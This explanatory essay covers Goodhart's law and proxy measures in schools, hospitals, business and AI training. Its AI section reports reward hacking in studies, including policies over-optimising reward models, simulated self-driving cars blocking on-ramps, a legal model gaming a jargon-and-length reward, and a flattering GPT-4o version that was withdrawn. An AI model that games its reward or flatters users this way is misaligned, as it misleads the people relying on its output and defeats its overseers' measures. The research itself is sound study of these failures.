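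*U.S. News* later began to count part-time students, which ended one way of gaming its rankings and made others more attractive. John and colleagues call such a cycle of tricks and countermeasures a proxy treadmill, and expect it to make measures steadily more complicated. Schools could also lie. In 2012 the American Bar Association fined the University of Illinois law school $250,000 for publishing false test scores and grades over several years.

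Interviews are good evidence that these tactics existed and that deans felt pressure to use them, but weaker evidence of how much the rankings changed legal education, because people may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter* (2006) provides a statistical check by following schools over time. It found that even small changes in rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted in later years.

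Many of those small changes were statistically random. If chance lifts a school by a few places, it attracts better applicants, and their scores then help to justify the higher rank. The link between rank and student quality can grow stronger even though no school has improved its teaching. An observer who checked the ranking only against entering students' scores would conclude that it was becoming more accurate.

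In late 2022 Yale's law school stopped supplying data for the *U.S. News* ranking, and many other leading schools followed. *U.S. News* gave less weight to reputation but continued to rank the schools with publicly available data, and they could not stop applicants from reading the list.

### Test scores in Kentucky

Test scores allow a more direct comparison, because the same population can take two tests, only one of which has consequences. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, gave cash rewards to schools whose scores rose enough, and sanctioned schools whose scores fell. Samples of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools or pupils.

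*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the gains on the two. The table gives these gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Subject and grade | Period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
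| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

If the state's gains had reflected general improvement in reading and mathematics, much of that improvement should have appeared on the other test. About a quarter of the gain in mathematics appeared there, and none of the gain in reading did.

The two tests did not cover all the same material, so some of the missing gain may have been real learning that NAEP did not test. But Kentucky had based its test partly on NAEP's framework, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pupils may also have tried less hard on NAEP because it didn't matter, but this would hide a gain only if their effort fell over the period. The most likely explanation is that much of the teaching raised scores specifically on Kentucky's test.

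Scores can be inflated without cheating. A teacher who drops geometry because it rarely comes up responds to the test much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder responds to the bonus. But some teachers do cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test records for classrooms with suspicious strings of identical answers and large gains that vanished the following year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year.

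Later work also found real learning. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every American state to hold schools accountable for test scores, which some states already did. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) used those states as a comparison group and measured results on NAEP, a national test on which schools had nothing to gain from inflating scores. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but the study found no improvement in fourth-grade reading. Pressure to raise state test scores had apparently improved mathematics in general, which would not have happened if teachers had only drilled students on their own state's questions.

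### Hospital waiting times in England

Around 2000, patients in England's National Health Service could wait more than a year for an operation. The government introduced a regime that critics called "targets and terror". It set maximum waits for planned operations and gradually lowered them, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Another target required hospitals to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. From 2001 the government also published an annual rating of each hospital, from no stars to three, and managers of hospitals with no stars could lose their jobs.

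*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of how hospitals and ambulance services responded to targets. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department, because the clock for the four-hour waiting target started only when they came in. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to show that they had met an eight-minute target. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying about 1,000 follow-up appointments a month. Its clinical director reported that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

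The eye hospital is an especially clear example of effort moving from an unmeasured task to a measured one. The hospital saw new patients sooner, which benefited them, but the shift harmed patients whose appointments did not count towards the target.

Bevan and Hood also reported large improvements. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by 2004 only about 5 percent did. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement was real, because the hospitals that supplied them were under threat. The fall could also have had other causes, such as the extra money the health service was receiving.

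Scotland had a similar health service to England's but did not adopt England's combination of published ratings and threats to managers' jobs. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared waiting times for planned operations in the two countries before and after England introduced this regime. The proportion of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The comparison removes influences that affected both countries equally, but assumes that their waiting times would have moved in parallel without the regime.

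In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper and colleagues then looked for the damage that multitask theory predicts. They found little sign that English hospitals had moved effort away from less closely watched care or discharged patients in worse health. This is consistent with the evidence from Bristol, since national averages can hide serious harm at one hospital, but it suggests that shorter waits did not usually cause such harm.

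*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) tested for several of the side effects that critics of the four-hour target for emergency departments had predicted, and found no evidence of them. But *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that the target did distort decisions. An unusual number of patients left the department just before the four hours were up, and doctors admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive. The paper also compared patients near the limit with those whose waits the target was unlikely to affect. It estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14 percent.

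Here, a cluster of departures just before the deadline accompanied fewer deaths, although an auditor would look for such a cluster as a sign of gaming. Some of the patients hurried out of the department were being treated earlier. Patients also want shorter waits, whereas Lincoln Electric never wanted keystrokes for their own sake. In Baker's terms, the angle between the target and the good was probably small for emergency patients and much larger for the follow-up patients in Bristol.

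Targets do not always corrupt, at least in the sense of leaving people worse off or making the figures worthless. In the years after July 2015, English hospitals as a whole missed the four-hour standard month after month, although the government had by then relaxed it to 95 percent of patients. Managers would presumably have produced good figures if they could have done so at will.

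## Does the divergence appear in AI systems trained or judged by proxies?

AI researchers have found the divergence repeatedly, though not in every system. They can train the same system many times, optimizing it a little harder for the proxy each time, and score every version on both the proxy and a separate standard. Nobody can run a similar experiment on England's hospitals, because the same hospitals can't be run both with and without the four-hour target. The weak point in much of the AI work is the separate standard, which is often another AI model.

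### Training with a reward model

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of pairs.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score. They adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts which response people chose. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88 percent chance.
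3. Developers optimise the language model against the reward model, which can score millions of responses without asking anyone.

One way to do the last step is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, much as the health service picked one of its 1,000 exercise programmes. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in many small steps so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses.

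Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure here by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. The divergence is zero if both policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new policy shifts probability towards responses that the original rarely produces. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 when n is 1, about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

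### A synthetic judge

Asking people to judge every version of a model would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

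The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain by twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger, so a larger reward model can be optimised further before the gold score starts to fall.

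They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Training reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold score, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Of the two language model sizes tested, the larger gained less because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

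Normally distributed, independent errors like those in the exercise trials cannot explain the fall, because they would only slow the gold score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length may no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models give very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

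Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged the results. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

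Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. They model the task as choosing among many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution, with only a set of comparisons as a guide. The average gain over the original policy then cannot exceed

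σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are candidates for a given request.

Under this formula, extra data soon add little. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent. The KL divergence worth allowing rises from about 7 to about 13, and more optimisation beyond that point cannot raise the limit.

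To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. The peak gold score rose with the square root of log M, which accounted for 97 to 99 percent of its variation. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fit almost as well. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels.

Their theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it then falls. Their proof uses an ideal proxy, which a trained reward model falls short of. The ideal proxy gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply, and optimising this score further cannot lower the true reward on average.

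Developers may be able to predict the breaking point for one family of models, but only after measuring the true reward on similar models. In these experiments, the gold model supplied that measurement. The result may qualify the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

### Can the gold standard be wrong?

The gold model that stands in for human judgment in Gao and colleagues' experiment is itself a proxy. They acknowledge that the experiment captures the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. As an example of the second gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People may also approve of responses that do them no good, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

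*Correlated Proxies* also used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward in its chatbot experiment. Its other experiments included a comparison run trained on the true reward, but this one did not, because enough optimisation could exploit the large model as well. Gold scores may therefore miss some of the damage, particularly if the two models share the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

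In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They then scored it against an answer key on 320 new yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy fell from 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2 percent. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of its responses that contained an answer in the required form fell from 90 percent to 10.9 percent.

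The setup probably contributed to this result. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer had to come last, but the reward for length continued beyond that limit, so the model could fill the space before answering. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model ran out of room or learned to avoid committing to an answer. Few developers would use so crude a reward, but the training record is still instructive because the proxy rose steadily while the measure of correct answers stayed flat.

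### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the curve geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a many-dimensional version of a polygon. A reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it rises fastest in one direction. They measure the mismatch between the proxy and the true reward by the angle between their directions, much like distortion in Baker's model of pay.

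Suppose a robot can do up to six cleanings a week, divided between an attic and a kitchen. Each attic cleaning is worth 1 and each kitchen cleaning 2, but the proxy swaps these values. As vectors, the true values (1, 2) and the proxy values (2, 1) point about 37 degrees apart.

| Stage | Attic cleanings | Kitchen cleanings | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Week is full | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
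| Proxy at its maximum | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

At first, the robot raises the proxy fastest by adding two attic cleanings for every kitchen cleaning, which also raises the true reward. Once the week is full, it can raise the proxy only by replacing kitchen cleanings with attic ones. Each replacement adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

A policy that starts inside the shape and follows the proxy's direction raises the true reward as long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so later stretches are more likely to lower the true reward.

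This suggests a stopping rule. If the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, the true reward cannot fall while the path stays within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction. A designer can track how much the proxy reward rises per unit of movement, and stop when that rate falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the example, sin θ is 0.6. When the week fills up, the rate drops to 0.32 of the fastest possible, so the robot stops at four attic and two kitchen cleanings.

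The rule protects against the worst case, so it can stop too early when the proxy is better than the designer feared. Suppose an attic cleaning is really worth 3 and a kitchen cleaning 1. The true direction is then only 8 degrees from the proxy's, but a designer who knows only that it is within 37 degrees will stop at the same point. The true reward there is 14, and continuing would have raised it to 18.

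Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they had set the true reward themselves. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The 19.3 percent is a poor guide to how often real systems fail, because the researchers drew the rewards at random. Early stopping also depends on a correct limit for the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer must get from some knowledge of the true reward.

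### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Even when it maximises the proxy, the cleaning robot does more good than a robot that never cleans, so whether to call this a failure depends on the comparison. *Correlated Proxies* compares against a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy.

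In a traffic simulation from the paper, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true aim is short journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic ordinarily means shorter journeys. But when the self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving did not reflect its effect on journey times.

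The paper reports these true rewards for five environments. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
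| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Pursuing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every case, but pursuing it with a penalty for departing from the base policy did better in every case. An imperfect proxy can therefore bring real gains, at least as measured by these simulations and the chatbot's gold model. The second-to-last column somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve, because the type and strength of penalty were chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

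A theorem in the paper explains why such a penalty can work. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r.

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the base policy did, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If the average ratio is 2, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.63. If the average ratio is 10, χ² is 9 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.34. The same proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence of a true gain when behaviour has changed more.

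RLHF usually penalises KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and base policies' probabilities, so it puts a weaker penalty on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. It also compares the two policies one action at a time. In the insulin simulation, each slightly smaller dose looked close to ordinary treatment, but together they took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The most successful penalty in that simulation compared the policies' glucose levels and doses over time.

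*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same base-policy standard and proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback does not fall below that standard.

### When a penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The policy can get around the penalty by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing a response whose reward is far too high.

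Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1 in t², which is a heavy tail. An error above 1,000 then occurs in one in a million of the original model's responses. A new policy could copy the original model 99 percent of the time and produce a response with an error that large the other 1 percent, which would raise the average score by about 10 or more. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the KL divergence required if errors followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

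| Error sought | How often the new policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |

When the scoring errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same extra score with less and less divergence by producing rarer responses with larger errors. Nearly all its responses stay as good as before, and none has to be better. When the errors have an exponential tail, the penalty on divergence still limits this.

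Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. Using the best text they found in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, so it was a very poor way to exploit the model.

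Light-tailed errors are reassuring about one kind of failure, but they do not guarantee good results when the errors depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues say they seem to in practice. For instance, if a reward model favours length, its larger errors on padded answers could produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found.

Kwa and colleagues prove that failing policies exist, but training may not find one. They note that capping the reward model's scores would rule out such policies, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

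### Benchmark scores and real work

People also use proxies to judge finished systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models, and the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on this index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. When their output was graded by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

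The models' weaknesses in research were ones that automatic grading can easily miss. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings, and chose their own output over better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on the previous round of tests, gives several reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work. Benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is construct underrepresentation in Messick's sense. Developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, as schools in Kentucky taught to the state's test. Many benchmarks also compare models with earlier models, so a high score need not mean a model can do a person's job.

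Combining the scores hides further differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a company choosing a model to write software would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

Human grading of real tasks measures the good more closely than an automatic score does, but it still covers only some of the work. The October round had 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite finding it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expected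 the most advanced models to matter less. The two rankings can differ without either being wrong, because they cover different work.

Users cannot always check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and found three flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common such problems are.

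Some evaluations replace human graders with AI judges, which adds another proxy. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with the actual results of simulated customer-service tasks, such as whether the right booking was in the database. The judge passed 17 percent of the failed attempts when it used a general scoring guide, and 12 percent when it used a guide developed from attempts whose outcomes were known. The improvement came from only three attempts, so it may be due to chance.

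### Code written and software released

Outcomes outside the laboratory provide a different kind of check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what happened next. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, increased their output by these factors:

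| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Releases of finished software rose by 30 percent, a substantial gain but far less than a manager who judged the tools by lines of code would expect.

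The gap between code written and software released can arise without anyone gaming the measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. The amount of code was a better guide to output when writing it took up more of the work. That relation no longer held once tools made code easier to write, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism.

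The study is observational, so developers who were about to become busier may have been more likely to adopt the tools. The researchers found no sign that the two groups had already been diverging, and similar tests on coding tools without AI supported the method.

The number of software releases is also a proxy, because software does most of its good when people use it. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

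## How does a measure replace the good in its users' thinking?

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for the mistake of treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Suppose a manager pays programmers by the line of code, and the line count climbs while the number of users stays flat. A manager who still knows that the firm needs software that people will use has a reason to change the scheme. One who has come to think of the line count as productivity sees no reason to change it, because the count is rising.

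### Experiments on surrogation

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the name "surrogation" for the mistake of treating a measure as if it were the good it stands for, and reported two experiments on what encourages it. Participants whose pay depended on one measure of a firm's strategy were more prone to surrogation than those whose pay depended on several.

Such results are hard to interpret because people who earn money from a measure have a selfish reason to favour it, even if they see its faults clearly. Better evidence comes from situations where favouring the measure no longer earns them money. Choi and colleagues found that the tendency persisted after the bonus ended, and even when favouring the measure would have cost participants money.

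One explanation draws on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, a hospital manager who wonders whether patients are getting good care may find that hard to judge and instead judge the waiting times shown on a screen. People make this switch only when the good is hard to grasp, the measure is easy to see, and they don't consciously reject the substitution. Having several measures makes them more likely to reject it. If waits are falling while infections rise, the manager has to ask which figure better reflects the quality of care.

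A later experiment gives an idea of how much pay can matter. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and to choose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but bigger savings came with lower quality, and the instructions warned that poorer water could seriously affect very old, very young or ill residents. Half the participants received a fixed $5 on top of a fee for taking part. The other half received a bonus of 20 percent of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency.

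Akinyele also varied the description of the city council. In one version, the council wanted the largest savings within the acceptable range regardless of the consultant's warnings, and in the other it took the warnings into account. The table shows the average option chosen, from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean larger savings.

| Description of the council | Fixed pay | Bonus for savings |
|---|---|---|
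| Ignores warnings | 4.85 | 7.20 |
| Considers warnings | 4.26 | 6.76 |
| Both versions together | 4.56 | 6.98 |

The bonus moved choices by about 2.4 options, a large effect of roughly one standard deviation. This is little evidence of how participants were thinking, because the bonus rewarded savings directly, and someone who wanted the money would have chosen a high option without confusing savings with good management. The council's attitude made no significant difference, but with only 40 people on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a whole option.

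A measure can replace the good in people's thinking even when no bonus depends on it. *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers lose sight of the strategy. It also supports the idea that thinking about the measure takes less effort than thinking about the strategy. In a brain-imaging experiment, greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation, as one would expect if avoiding it takes effort. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups with and without a measure, because people who take longer over a decision may differ in other ways too.

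### What reduces surrogation

In a second paper, *Strategy Selection*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had helped to choose a strategy were less likely to treat its measures as the strategy itself. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. A firm that consults its managers at length but gives them no part in the choice may therefore do little to prevent this substitution.

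Letting managers change the measures can also help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) reports an experiment on product innovation in which some managers worked with a flexible measurement system and others with a rigid one. The flexible system reduced surrogation and improved investment decisions, particularly in a fast-changing business environment. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, the researchers suggest that being able to change a measure reminds managers that it is separate from the strategy. They imagine a carmaker that measures innovation by the number of new features in each model. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, a manager who is allowed to revise the measure has an opportunity to reconsider what innovation means for the firm.

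Jeremiah Bentley tested a simpler remedy, asking people to explain their decisions in writing. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* illustrates the problem using the example of technicians whose employer counts the support tickets they close per shift. They can raise the count by closing tickets quickly, whether or not they have fixed the fault. Bentley found that written explanations reduced both this kind of gaming and people's tendency to mistake the measure for the good it stands for.

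Bentley's results also suggest how gaming can turn into surrogation. A technician who closes tickets early to earn a bonus knows that some customers still have a problem, and this is uncomfortable. The technician can remove the discomfort by no longer closing tickets early, or by coming to believe that a closed ticket nearly always means a satisfied customer. The effect was stronger in people who particularly dislike inconsistency, which supports this explanation. If it is right, a bonus can change what people believe about a measure by first changing what they do.

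### Wells Fargo

The usual example from business is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. It tracked this by cross-selling, the number of products it sold to each customer. Over time, they say, the measure replaced the strategy, and pursuing cross-selling ruined many of those relationships.

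The case fits surrogation, but employees would probably have behaved much the same without it. They faced demanding quotas, daily tracking and bonuses, so they had reason to open false accounts even if they never mistook an account for a relationship. The managers' behaviour is stronger evidence of surrogation. An internal investigation found that they considered it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to gain one good one. This is a strange policy for people who are thinking about relationships, though managers also had their own targets to meet. The bank later abolished its sales goals and began using at least a dozen measures of its focus on customers. Because it changed so much at once, we cannot tell from its later conduct which change mattered.

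Some executives want a degree of surrogation. In a field study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior executives designed dashboards so that their subordinates would work to the figures. If the figures are well chosen, a supervisor who simply follows them may serve the company's strategy better than one who acts on a personal interpretation of it.

### Value capture

Surrogation is mistaking a measure for the good it stands for. Value capture, as Nguyen describes it, is a change in what governs a person's choices, and it can happen to someone who doesn't make that mistake.

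Nguyen tells of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She was looking forward to operas, museums and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbit step counters. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship. They pursued the step count even though, if asked, they would no doubt have agreed that it is not the same as health, let alone a good holiday.

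Value capture has three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit version of some value, usually in a simplified, standardised or numerical form.
3. The explicit version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that part of life, and the agent has not adapted it.

The third condition excludes most of the ways people learn values from one another. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz by pointing out the thrill of live improvisation, and Nguyen gradually worked out what else in the music was moving. The value came from the friend, but Nguyen adapted it. Nguyen suspects the friend would have been disappointed to find, ten years later, that Nguyen's taste was an exact copy of her own.

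The second condition requires no reward or pressure. When the United Nations began ranking countries on its Human Development Index, governments became intensely concerned with their positions, although the ranking brought no concrete benefits. Nguyen takes this as a case of capture, but it could also be ordinary politics, since a minister can boast about a rise in the ranking or suffer for a fall. The same doubt applies to the law students who chose schools by rank, because employers care about rank too. As with bonuses in the experiments, it is hard to tell whether people value the number or what it gets them.

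Capture can happen even when a person had no earlier value to displace. A student who has never thought about what a legal career is for can adopt the ranking in place of an answer. Nguyen counts this as capture too, and such a student cannot compare the new value with an earlier one.

### Controlled use and the two forms of capture

People need simple targets. "Walk 8,000 steps" is easier to act on in a busy week than "feel at home in your body." Nguyen doesn't object to using a step counter as long as the wearer still judges the target by their fuller idea of health. After a few months, the wearer asks whether walking has made them happier or less stiff, and then keeps, changes or drops the target. Similarly, a future campaigner for immigration reform may consult the law school rankings because a well-known school brings influence, but choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism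 better.

Nguyen distinguishes two ways in which a metric can escape this control. In wholesale capture, the stated value itself changes, as when someone enters a profession for joy and ends up caring only about money. In application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. With the step counter, the possibilities look like this:

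| | What the wearer professes to value | Daily target | How the wearer judges the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled use | Health | Steps | By energy, comfort and strength |
| Application capture | Health | Steps | By the step total |
| Wholesale capture | Steps | Steps | By the step total |

Application capture is harder to notice from inside than wholesale capture because people's answers stay the same when they ask themselves what they value, which is the obvious way to check. An academic might go into philosophy for truth and understanding, and twenty years later still sincerely say she values them. If she then asks whether her work has advanced understanding, she looks up her citations, sees that they have risen, and concludes that it has. Wholesale capture would change her first answer, so she could discover the difference by talking to an old friend or reading an old diary.

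Neither form necessarily feels like a loss. Nguyen contrasts capture with alienation, in which people are thought to feel divided and cut off from their work. Someone captured by a metric can be energetic and wholehearted, with no inner conflict to make them question the metric.

Other people may also be unable to tell controlled use from capture. As long as steps and health rise together, a person who cares about health and one who cares only about steps will take the same walks. They behave differently only when more walking no longer improves health, for instance when a knee begins to hurt. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. These reports make it plausible that people can slide from controlled use into capture without deciding to, but they don't show how often this happens.

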